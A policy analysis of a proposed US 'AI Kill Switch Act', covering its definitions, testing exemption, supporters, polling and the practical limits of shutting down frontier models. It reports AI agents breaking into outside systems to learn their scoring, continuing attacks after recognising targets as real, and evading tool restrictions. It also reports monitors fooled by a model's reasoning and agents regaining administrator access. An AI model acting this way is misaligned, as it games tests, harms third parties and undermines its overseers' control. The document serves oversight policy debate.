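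- a "loss-of-control scenario".

An incident can be covered without causing harm, except in the category for conduct that causes deaths or economic damage. For example, a model that deleted one line from a safety log would meet the definition of concealment even if nothing else happened. Interference with a shutdown is covered whether it comes from the model or from a person, such as an employee who ignores the instruction or a hacker who blocks it.

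A loss-of-control scenario is one in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The draft gives four examples: disobeying instructions when critical infrastructure or something else of high importance is at stake, changing operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and getting unauthorised access to its own weights. The draft introduces these examples with "including", so other behaviour can count too.

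The word "goal" in the bill's definition of escaping control is ambiguous. Many of this year's incidents involved agents that pursued their assigned tasks by methods nobody had approved. If only the final goal matters, an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers to complete its task has not escaped control in the bill's sense. If each step towards the task can be a goal, the break-in is an unintended goal and meets the definition. The draft's examples favour the second reading, since a model could subvert its monitors to finish the job it was given. A company that didn't want to report an incident would prefer the first reading.

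In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wanted its agents to find and exploit software weaknesses, but the agents' goal was to be marked correct, and they broke into another company to learn how the marking worked. That looks like an unintended goal on either reading. Concealment fits less well. The agents aimed to deceive a scoring program that they expected to check their methods, but OpenAI's version had no such check, so there was no mechanism to hide from. Nothing suggests that the breach caused $100 million in damage. Loss of control is therefore the most likely category, as long as the breach is not excluded because it began in a test.

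### The testing exemption

All four kinds of event count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to expose a system's flaws.

An exemption of this kind makes sense because companies might otherwise run fewer or easier tests of their models. Developers test whether a model will deceive its monitors or resist being turned off, and sometimes it does. Without an exemption, a company would have to report each of those results within 15 days, and the Secretary could respond to any of them with an emergency order.

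But the Hugging Face breach also resulted from a test. CyberScoop concludes that the bill excludes "the exact scenarios that prompted lawmakers" to act. The bill's drafters wrote the exemption before the breach became public.

The opposing argument rests on the definition of red-teaming. To qualify, testing must take place "in a controlled environment", simulate real-world conditions and use an adversarial method. OpenAI's agents had left the test environment and were inside Hugging Face's live systems, which were neither simulated nor under OpenAI's control. On this view, the exemption stopped applying once the agents got out. The word "outside" supports this if it refers to where an event happens, because the break-in happened at Hugging Face.

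However, the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the draft does not define. The draft defines red-teaming as structured testing that meets certain conditions, including a controlled environment, which implies that structured testing does not always require one. OpenAI could argue that its evaluation was structured testing because it was a planned series of tasks with a scoring system, and that it was still running while the agents were inside Hugging Face. Some of the agents had gone there to improve their score.

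A judge could answer that "other structured testing" means testing similar to red-teaming, and that Congress is unlikely to have intended a law about loss of control to exempt the moment when control is lost. That result would be more sensible, but the wording gives the company at least as good a case. Lawyers for a company with 15 days to decide whether to report would tell it that it probably did not have to.

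The exemption would not obviously apply to the agents' messages and internet access in May, before the breach, because these occurred during training rather than testing. These early warning signs, which harmed nobody, may therefore have been easier to bring under the bill than the break-in itself.

SB 53, California's law on the safety of frontier models, did not cover the breach either (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, a California politician, called that a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

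### Incidents in other companies' tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

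All four cases happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

In one test, Opus 4.7 was told to attack an invented company whose name matched a real website. In four separate runs, it attacked the real website instead, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued.

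In another test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The January case involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

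In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model's behaviour barely changed, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that justifies carrying on.

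The change matters for the bill because whether an incident counts as a loss-of-control scenario depends on what the developer intended. Anthropic intended Claude to attack a target and find a hidden piece of data, and it says the models never pursued anything beyond that. If only final goals count, the incidents do not qualify, even given Anthropic's September findings. But a model could also depart from what its developer intended by pursuing its assigned goal recklessly, if the bill covers unapproved methods.

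It is also unclear whether the Mythos 5 case involved concealment, because the draft's definition does not say whether a model must mean to mislead its monitor or only has to succeed in doing so. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions. But when the company ran one of its newer monitors over the transcript, the monitor missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Some analyses of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that it was less confident than its statements implied.

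Other developers reported similar events. On 5 August Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an outside organisation during a test. According to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), this happened because a misconfiguration by Irregular left internet access open. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular. Google said Gemini stopped in each case once it determined that the company was real. OpenAI (2026) also reported that one of its models had exploited a real website in an Irregular test.

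The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its staff found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. It reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public, and it put attack code on a server that anyone on the internet could reach. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour.

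OpenAI still described the institute's test networks as "controlled". A company that wanted to use the exemption could argue the same, because the testers had chosen the conditions, set the limits and were monitoring the network. That argument is harder to make for the Irregular tests, because nobody knew until long afterwards that the internet was accessible. Even if those tests were not controlled, they were structured, because they had written tasks and a defined way to succeed.

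It is not clear that any of these companies would have had to report anything. Anthropic could contact only two of the three organisations affected in its first three cases, and neither had noticed the break-in. The public learned of those incidents because OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for them, and Anthropic then chose to publish what it found.

### The definitions applied to real cases

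The table applies the draft as written, assuming that it had been in force at the time.

| Case | Model and company | Testing exemption | Kind of incident | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI qualifies; its unreleased model counts only on the company-wide reading | Disputed: agents left the test | Loss of control | Could go either way |
| Flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, June | Fable 5 had no 2025 revenue of its own | May apply: researchers found the flaw | None | Not covered |
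| Claude break-ins in Irregular's tests | Opus models may be too cheap; one model was internal | Probably applies | Loss of control, if methods count | Probably not covered |
| Muse Spark 1.1 break-in | Meta's revenue from the model is hard to isolate | Probably applies | Loss of control, if methods count | Probably not covered |
| UK institute's tests | Two commercial models, both released in 2026 | Probably applies | Loss of control, if methods count | Probably not covered |
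| Claude's actions during internal use | Depends on the model | Does not apply to ordinary work | Loss of control, if methods count | Possibly covered |

The June dispute is the clearest case. Amazon's researchers had shown that a user could get past Fable 5's safeguards and obtain help with hacking. The model itself had not got around its safety restrictions, resisted a shutdown or hidden anything. It had done what its user asked, and no one had died. The Secretary would therefore have had no covered incident on which to base an order, however serious the flaw was. The Commerce Department could still have used its export-control power, which the draft does not limit. The bill's procedure would be more orderly than the one Anthropic faced in June, but the government could not have used it for the problem it said it was responding to.

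Misuse could become a covered incident if it did enough damage. The bill covers deadly or costly conduct that "a developer or operator" did not intend. If a criminal used a model in an attack that killed ten people, the attack would probably qualify even though the criminal intended it, because the developer had not intended the model to help.

The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says that the real-world effects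 were minimal and that the behaviour was much less severe than the break-ins.

The exemption would not apply when a staff member was using Claude for ordinary work, because no test was under way. Evading a limit on a tool also resembles one of the draft's examples of lost control, in which a model changes its restrictions without permission, although getting around a rule is not quite the same as changing it. The case for coverage is therefore strongest for the mildest events in the table, and a company might have to report a model that shortened a web address but not one that broke into a security company.

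One of the form submissions shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as testing. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. That might be a structured test or a way of producing material for later use. If it was not a test, the incident could be a loss-of-control scenario, because a murder inquiry is arguably a high-stakes context. In practice the question would probably not arise, because a model as small as Haiku 4.5 is unlikely to have cost $100 million to develop.

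### Acting before an incident

The draft gives no power to act before a covered incident "has occurred", though supporters and reporters often describe one. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article that Lieu's office republished, describes shutting models down in an "imminent or catastrophic-risk event". CFO Dive describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

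These descriptions are more accurate than they first appear, because most covered incidents do not require any harm. If a company's model disabled part of its monitoring during ordinary use, that would be a covered incident even if the company's engineers noticed within minutes. The Secretary could then order the company to suspend the model before it did anything worse. Tom's Hardware describes this power too narrowly in saying that the department could act when a model "causes catastrophic harm".

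Developers test models to find dangers before anyone gets hurt, but the bill gives the Secretary no emergency power over dangers found this way. If researchers found that a model on public sale could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the discovery would not be a covered incident, because no one would have used the ability yet and the exemption would cover the test that revealed it. The company would have to be able to shut the model down but would not have to do so.

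### What CISA could change by rule

When updating the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" each year, the Secretary would have to consider, among other things, the burden on small businesses, how capable the models are, how companies deploy them and how they make the weights available. The Secretary would also have to consider the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons.

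CISA could use that authority to fix most of the problems with the size tests. It could specify which computing counts towards the $100 million, lower the figure as prices fall, or add a test of what a model can do. It could also say that revenue from all of a company's models counts together, and that a company's unreleased models are covered once the company qualifies. Its authority would be less certain if it dropped the revenue test and covered a laboratory that sold nothing, since a court might consider that a replacement of the definition and not an update. CISA could not change the exemption for non-commercial use, because the draft makes the updating power subject to it.

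The draft gives the Secretary no similar power over "covered incident", "loss-of-control scenario" or "red-teaming". CISA could still explain in its reporting rule how it interprets the testing exemption, and most companies would probably follow its guidance rather than risk a fine. But under the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, federal judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. If OpenAI challenged an order, the D.C. Circuit would decide for itself whether a break-in that began in a test was "outside" the test.

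Congress could settle that question with a one-sentence amendment limiting the exemption to events whose effects stay within the systems that the testers have permission to use. The exemption would then still cover a model that misbehaved inside a sealed test, but not the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the companies that Claude, Gemini and Muse Spark attacked. The amendment would also deal with the UK institute's tests, where agents had permission to use the internet but not to attack anything on it. A second amendment would have to make clear that a developer can lose control of a model through the model's methods as well as its goals. It would preferably set a minimum level of seriousness, so that CISA did not receive reports of incidents as minor as a shortened link. Congress would need a third amendment to let the Secretary act on a danger found in testing, because a rule cannot change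 the bill's words "has occurred" to "might occur".

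## The case for the bill: its sponsors and the groups that back it

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran argue for the bill in broader terms than its definitions use. Lieu, who has argued for it at greater length, wants companies to be able to turn off any very powerful model they run and the government to have a procedure for making them do so.

### Lieu's argument

Lieu (2026) makes the fullest case for the bill in *AI is already too powerful*, an op-ed he published three weeks after introducing it. Much of the op-ed is about how AI agents behave. Lieu argues that an agent will do whatever finishes its task, without the common sense that would stop a person. To illustrate that common sense, he imagines sending his son out with $4 for a gallon of milk that now costs $5. His son would come home without the milk, and it would not occur to him to rob a bank for the missing dollar.

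Lieu's real example is an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. It later explained that it had been trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials and should have asked first. Lieu, who has a computer science degree, is wary of agents. About a year earlier, he used an agent to pitch an article to the Los Angeles Times and created a new email account for it because he could not predict what it would do with his real one.

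The op-ed opens with the Hugging Face breach, in which a sandbox failed to contain the models inside it. Lieu expects adequate guardrails to get harder to build as models get smarter. He stresses that the model acted without malice and "was just trying to finish its homework". He finds this more worrying than malice, because someone could give an equally relentless model a harmful goal.

Lieu also argues that if containment sometimes fails, officials will sometimes need to stop a model quickly. In June they had to improvise with export-control law, which he calls "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and which set no thresholds for how much risk would justify action. He concludes that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", so Congress should decide in advance who can order a shutdown and on what grounds.

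Investigators' findings about the breach mostly support the first part of this, but they change the explanation. Lieu writes that the model went to Hugging Face for an answer key. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised. They could state the rule and broke it anyway, unlike someone who has no idea that robbing a bank is wrong. This is arguably a better reason for an outside control than Lieu's, because it suggests that explaining the rules to a model more clearly would not be enough.

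The breach is weaker evidence for the bill's central requirement. OpenAI could stop its models and began doing so when an alarm went off, but the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended days earlier. A legal duty to have an off switch would not have made the company notice sooner. The April accident is also weaker evidence, because an agent can probably delete a database before anyone can intervene.

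Lieu's point about procedure doesn't depend on either example. The government has already forced a model off the market without a law written for the purpose, and it could do so again whether or not the bill passes, even if rogue agents turn out to be rare. This is the hardest part of Lieu's case to answer, although the bill would add a new power while leaving the export-control power in place.

At the launch, Rep. Ted Lieu's office went further, saying that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". As drafted, the bill would not have covered the flaw that led to the June order, and its testing exemption might have excluded the breach. In the same statement, the office blamed the breach on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's internal model carried out most of it.

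### Off switches and recalls

To show that the idea is ordinary, Lieu notes that manufacturing plants, subways, power grids and jet skis already have kill switches. On a jet ski, a cord attached to the rider cuts the engine if the rider falls off. He also cites the iPhone, which its owner can erase remotely if it is stolen.

Lieu also compares the bill with product recalls. His examples are the Food and Drug Administration for contaminated food, the Consumer Product Safety Commission for dangerous toys and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for cars with serious defects.

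These comparisons support different parts of the bill. A factory's operators control its emergency stop, so that comparison supports only requiring AI companies to build an off switch. Recalls are a precedent for letting a government agency order a company to withdraw a product. Someone could accept requiring the switch and still object to letting the government order its use.

The recall comparison would justify a broader power than the draft grants. A regulator can have a car recalled for a dangerous defect before anyone is hurt, while the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to wait for a covered incident. Recall laws also include their own protections for manufacturers.

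Lieu brought up cars again on CNBC on 6 August, comparing the bill to crash testing, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), a CNBC article republished by his office. He insisted that the bill would not stifle innovation. "We don't slow down how they build their models," he said. The requirement that a model can be shut down would apply once the model was complete.

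That is mostly right. The draft does not require a licence to train a model or government approval to release one, and none of the four actions companies must be able to take involves stopping training. Companies would still have to spend engineering time on the controls, and how much would depend on the rule CISA writes. Crash testing is an odd comparison, though, because manufacturers crash cars to find problems before customers drive them, and the bill requires no tests.

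In the same interview, Lieu said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He called them "a difficult problem" because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded and changed. He did not rule out including them in an alert system later. He said he wanted the bill passed this year because closed models were already hacking other companies.

### Moran's case

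Moran's statement at the launch was much shorter and did not mention rogue models or the June order. He began by supporting the technology, saying "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should." He then described the bill as a matter of stewardship, of making sure that people keep the ability to control what they build. He called for "achievable policy" and said he was glad to work with a member of the other party.

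A conservative who dislikes regulation could accept this argument, since Moran asked for control over AI without asking for less AI. But the argument mainly supports the duty on companies. If stewardship means that humans keep the ability to turn a model off, a company's own engineers could meet that requirement. Moran gave no separate reason for letting a cabinet secretary order them to act.

He said that AI should advance and that people should be able to control it. Politico took his statement to suggest that the bill would promote innovation, but he did not say that control would help AI advance.

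In June, before the breach, Rep. Nathaniel Moran introduced a separate bill on reporting AI incidents. His office's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, said the bill was needed because the country had no formal way to learn when something went wrong. The incident reports in the Kill Switch Act would serve the same purpose.

### Why five groups support it

Five advocacy groups provided statements for the launch: the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. The list at the end of Rep. Ted Lieu's press release mistakenly replaces the Future of Life Institute with "AI and National Security Lead", the job title of the institute's spokesman. The BBC's report on the launch, which Lieu's office republished as *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026),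 repeats the mistake.

Unlike Moran, the AI Policy Network makes a commercial argument for the bill. Its president, Mark Beall, expects developers who can monitor and shut down their agents to release products faster, enter markets where mistakes are more serious and win customers from competitors. He said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and Lieu used almost the same line in his op-ed.

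A hospital or a bank might well prefer an agent that its supplier can stop. But if this ability attracts customers, companies already have a reason to build it without a law. Beall's argument would be stronger if the law gave customers assurance they couldn't get from the company's own promises. The draft provides little such assurance because it requires no tests of the shutdown system.

The group also gives Congress a more alarming reason. According to Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*, its lobbying filings mention extreme risks to public safety from "uncontrolled superintelligence" (AI far more capable than humans). The two reasons are compatible, but the launch statement gives only the one that would appeal to business.

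Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI present the bill as a basic precaution. Brad Carson, a former congressman and the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that companies should never deploy an advanced model without a reliable off switch. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance, argues that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions or escapes control. He wants Congress to act before a crisis forces it to.

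In Lieu's press release, Carson describes the government acting when a model "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, MacKenzie's announcement for Carson's group, is closer to the draft, because it says the Secretary could order a shutdown after a serious incident.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supports the bill on national security grounds. Hamza Chaudhry, its national security lead, said that frontier models would soon be able to run cyberattacks at machine speed and give meaningful help with chemical and biological weapons. He added that models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. He concluded that the United States needs both the technical means and the legal authority to deactivate dangerous systems.

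The draft would only partly address these concerns, because it gives the Secretary no emergency power over dangers found in testing, such as the escape attempts that Chaudhry mentions. The Future of Life Institute also wants to go further than the draft. Its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, has argued that software guardrails are not enough and that AI chips need off switches built into the hardware, according to an institute newsletter.

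ControlAI campaigns against the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Connor Leahy, its US executive director, called the bill "a great step in the right direction" and welcomed the power it would give the government to shut down models that threaten national security. He also said that more work was needed on superintelligent AI, consistent with ControlAI's *About Us*, which states that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than humans. If that is true, a legal duty to keep an off switch may work for the models of the next few years but not for the systems that worry ControlAI most.

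The bill has some support outside these groups. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) encourages people to contact their representatives about it. The page cites the Hugging Face breach and a July open letter from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies concerned about the pace of development.

### The 86 per cent

Lieu writes that 86 per cent of voters "support requiring AI companies to maintain this capability". The figure comes from a survey of 1,007 likely voters that the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling organisation, ran on 10 and 11 June 2026. It ended the day before the Commerce Department's order and about a month before the breach, so neither event influenced the answers.

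The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed with the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Of those who answered, 86 per cent agreed, 6 per cent disagreed and 9 per cent were not sure. Agreement was 88 per cent among Democrats, 86 per cent among independents and 83 per cent among Republicans. It was lowest among voters under 35, at 74 per cent.

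The sentence does not mention a law, a duty on companies or a government order. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) acknowledges that the question specified no mechanism, and explains that an off switch could mean control over computer chips, the model itself or a data centre's power and network. Lieu's description is a reasonable guess at what respondents meant, but they did not endorse it. The poll provides no evidence on whether voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to have the power to use the switch.

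The format probably raised the figure too. People answering surveys tend to agree with statements put to them, and this one came with no counterargument. In the published questionnaire, it follows a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI. Support was lower when the institute described objections or offered a lighter alternative:

| Proposal | Objection or alternative given | For | Against |
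|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch | None | 86% | 6% |
| Mandatory safety and security measures | No regulation of AI systems | 78% | 8% |
| Required government review before release | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal safety review process | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control | 65% | 19% |
| Government safety testing | Government influence over companies, slower development | 59% | 23% |

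These proposals differ from the Kill Switch Act, but the bill includes a government power that the bill's opponents would attack. After a public argument, support for the bill would therefore more likely be close to the figures in the lower rows than to those in the first. That would still be a majority, and it would include Republicans, 65 per cent of whom supported government testing, compared with 56 per cent of Democrats.

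The pollster, the AI Policy Institute, also has close ties to the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) calls the network the institute's "sister advocacy organization". Daniel Colson heads both, according to a fundraising page on Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects. The institute published its questions and results in full, so readers can check the wording, but it chose the questions and recruited respondents from panels that people volunteer to join.

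Independent polls have asked different questions, so they can be used to check the 86 per cent figure only indirectly. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), by the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, cites an April 2025 survey by Noble Predictive Insights in which 64 per cent of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI. That is close to the figures in the lower rows of the table. In a Fox News poll conducted just after the institute's, 79 per cent of voters felt that they controlled technology rather than the reverse. One of the Fox News pollsters said that attitudes to AI regulation "remain fluid".

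Voters may also care less about the issue than the sponsors' figure suggests. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters, carried out for the magazine The Argument a week before the institute's, 27 per cent thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026). A member of Congress could reasonably conclude from all these polls that few voters would punish a vote either for or against the bill.

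### The charge of a single funder

Opponents of AI regulation say the groups campaigning for it depend on one circle of donors. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. The report describes "a tight network of donors" centred on Coefficient Giving, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's grant-making organisation. If this is true of the bill's five backers, their endorsements should carry less weight than five independent ones.

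Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, and nearly all of its money came from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to InfluenceWatch. Readers can check part of the charge against its grant records and the groups' own accounts.

It is correct about Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network and several individuals as supporters. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a grant of $3 million over two years, and its *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support* records the same amount for another nonprofit, which critics consider the group's sister organisation.

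It is wrong about the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *Finances* names the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made a very large gift in 2021, as its largest donor "by far". Open Philanthropy's grants to the institute between 2015 and 2020 total about $1.8 million, based on its *Future of Life Institute — General Support* (2016) and the related grants listed there. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* puts the total at $1.9 million. The institute spent $46 million in 2025, so those grants would have covered about two weeks of that year's spending.

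The charge is unproven for the other three groups. The AI Policy Network said on Manifund in 2025 that it needed at least $400,000 for the rest of the year and was applying to several sources. ControlAI describes itself as a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a kind of nonprofit that can lobby without publicly naming its funders, and its description lists no donors. None of these grant records tie the Alliance for Secure AI to Coefficient Giving.

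In response to concerns about its funding, Americans for Responsible Innovation says it operates "fully independently of our donors" and takes no money from for-profit corporations. The Future of Life Institute says that Buterin has no role in its decisions and that it accepts nothing from AI companies. Outsiders can check who gave money more easily than whether it bought influence. The five groups give different reasons for backing the bill, which is some evidence against one donor directing them, though a funder could also choose groups that already shared its views.

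The accusers also have a funding interest. The New York Post article quotes Nathan Leamer accusing the other side of pushing "AI doomerism". He runs Build American AI, which Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry. The article notes that Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors. Leading the Future does disclose its donors, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out in calling for the safety side to do the same.

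That criticism applies to one of the bill's supporters. Carson also speaks for Public First Action, a political group that does not disclose its donors but is known to have received $20 million from Anthropic, according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The money came from a company that the bill would regulate, though it did not go to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

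## Whether a frontier model can be shut down in practice

The AI Policy Institute did not tell voters what an "off switch" for AI would look like. No single device could shut down a large hosted model because it runs on many computers at once, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out. To stop one, a developer has to work through several layers, some of which other companies control.

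### From one session to the weights

The smallest shutdown stops one session, which is a single run of an agent for one customer. An agent consists of a model, which decides what to do, and a program, which carries out those decisions by running code or opening websites. Often the developer runs the model and the customer runs the program. The developer can cut the session off from the model almost at once, but anything the program has already started may continue.

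OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's models, describes a system that can stop a conversation when an agent seems to be misreading its instructions. The system reviews actions while the agent keeps working, so the agent may complete a harmful action before the system stops it, and stopping the agent does not undo the action. Depending on how the customer's software connects, OpenAI can block the rest of the conversation, can only send an alert, or does not use this system. An alert that lists a request as paused means only that OpenAI has registered a block, so the customer still has to check that its own software has stopped.

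A developer can also cancel an access key, the long password that a customer's program sends with each request. This cuts off every session using the key from the next request onwards. But an agent may also hold keys to a company's email or databases, and only the owners of those services can cancel them. According to Axios, a tool from Salesforce's MuleSoft lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

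To stop all inference, the developer changes the software that directs requests to the servers holding the weights, so that it refuses any request for that model. The developer can then unload the weights from the servers. A single such change can affect users everywhere. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026) reports that on 17 June a faulty configuration change made most of the frontier models in Copilot, the code-sharing site's programming assistant, unavailable in every region. The outage affected only Copilot, and the models came back a little over an hour later, after GitHub reversed the change.

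Cloud partners can also control access to a model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered Fable 5 through two services, one operated by Anthropic and the other, Bedrock, run on Amazon's infrastructure (AWS, 2026). When Anthropic withdrew the model, it could switch off its own service but had to ask Amazon to cut off Bedrock's customers.

#### What June showed

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best evidence that a company can stop a hosted model quickly. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. IsDown, a website that tracks outages, has a copy of Anthropic's status notice, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Its timestamp is equivalent to 8:50 p.m. in Washington, assuming the site uses universal time (UTC). Amazon announced 36 minutes later that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions,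 according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across Copilot the same day.

Anthropic's notice came three and a half hours after the letter, and Amazon's came four hours after it. Both figures include the time Anthropic spent reading the letter and deciding how to comply, so the technical work probably took less time.

The circumstances favoured a shutdown. The letter named the two models, so nobody had to work out what to switch off. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it, and no agent was trying to evade it. Anthropic announced only that it was removing users' access. Whether a company can shut down the copies its own researchers use is a separate question, and the evidence on that comes from OpenAI in July.

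#### Internal copies and the weights

Researchers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and may start new models from any of them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had to find every checkpoint from the model family that carried out most of the attack. It shut down the last one ten days after the first halt. OpenAI describes that checkpoint as "low-traffic", and a version that few people use is easy to overlook.

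OpenAI acted before it had a complete list. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused all frontier-model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. The pause also stopped harmless work, and a significant number of runs were still on hold four weeks later. A halt this broad can work even when a company does not know which version is at fault.

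An internal model is easier to pause when few people use it and the company watches them closely. OpenAI paused a model that had disproved a conjecture in geometry after staff saw unwanted behaviour during limited internal use. Staff wrote new tests based on that behaviour, then restored access under monitoring.

A stopped model still exists as a set of files, so the last step is to secure the weights. OpenAI moved the model family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their old locations and began changing the encryption keys. This step matches the bill's requirements most closely, because a company under an emergency order would have to preserve the weights rather than delete them.

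### Where the switch does not reach

When inference stops, an agent can make no further decisions, but everything it has installed or changed stays in place. In July the agents put a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Without a model to write those instructions, the program could have done little, but it would have kept running until Hugging Face removed it, because OpenAI had no control over the servers. A program that already contained all its instructions would not need the model.

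OpenAI had to clean up its own network too. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model had already found keys and code from the earlier attack in OpenAI's storage and used them to regain administrator access. They could still have done this if OpenAI had switched off the first model on 13 July but not cleaned up its network.

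In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containment from neutralisation. Containment stops an incident in progress by denying the AI system the computers, networks and power it depends on, while neutralisation removes the threat. If responders lift containment before neutralising the threat, they still face the same threat. Gruetzemacher adds that a hostile system might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices, and that these copies could start up again once the restrictions ended.

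#### Stolen and published weights

A developer's off switch cannot stop a model run from stolen weights. The thief can run it on any sufficiently powerful computers, and the developer may not know where they are. Whoever owns the computers could stop the model if told what was running. None of the four actions in the bill concerns theft, so a company could comply with all of them and still protect its weights badly. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends that governments try to strengthen the protection of weights.

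In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building the control into hardware, using AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Withholding the licence would stop any model running on those chips, including a stolen one. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need stronger protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to AI chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all the most advanced ones. Chips already in use without it would still not be covered.

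People can run their own copies of open-weight models without stealing the weights. Rep. Ted Lieu said in an interview, which his office republished, that the bill as written would not affect these models. The draft's wording could in principle cover a company that published a model's weights and also earned enough from a hosted version. That company could turn off its own service, but the downloaded copies would keep running, so in practice Lieu is right.

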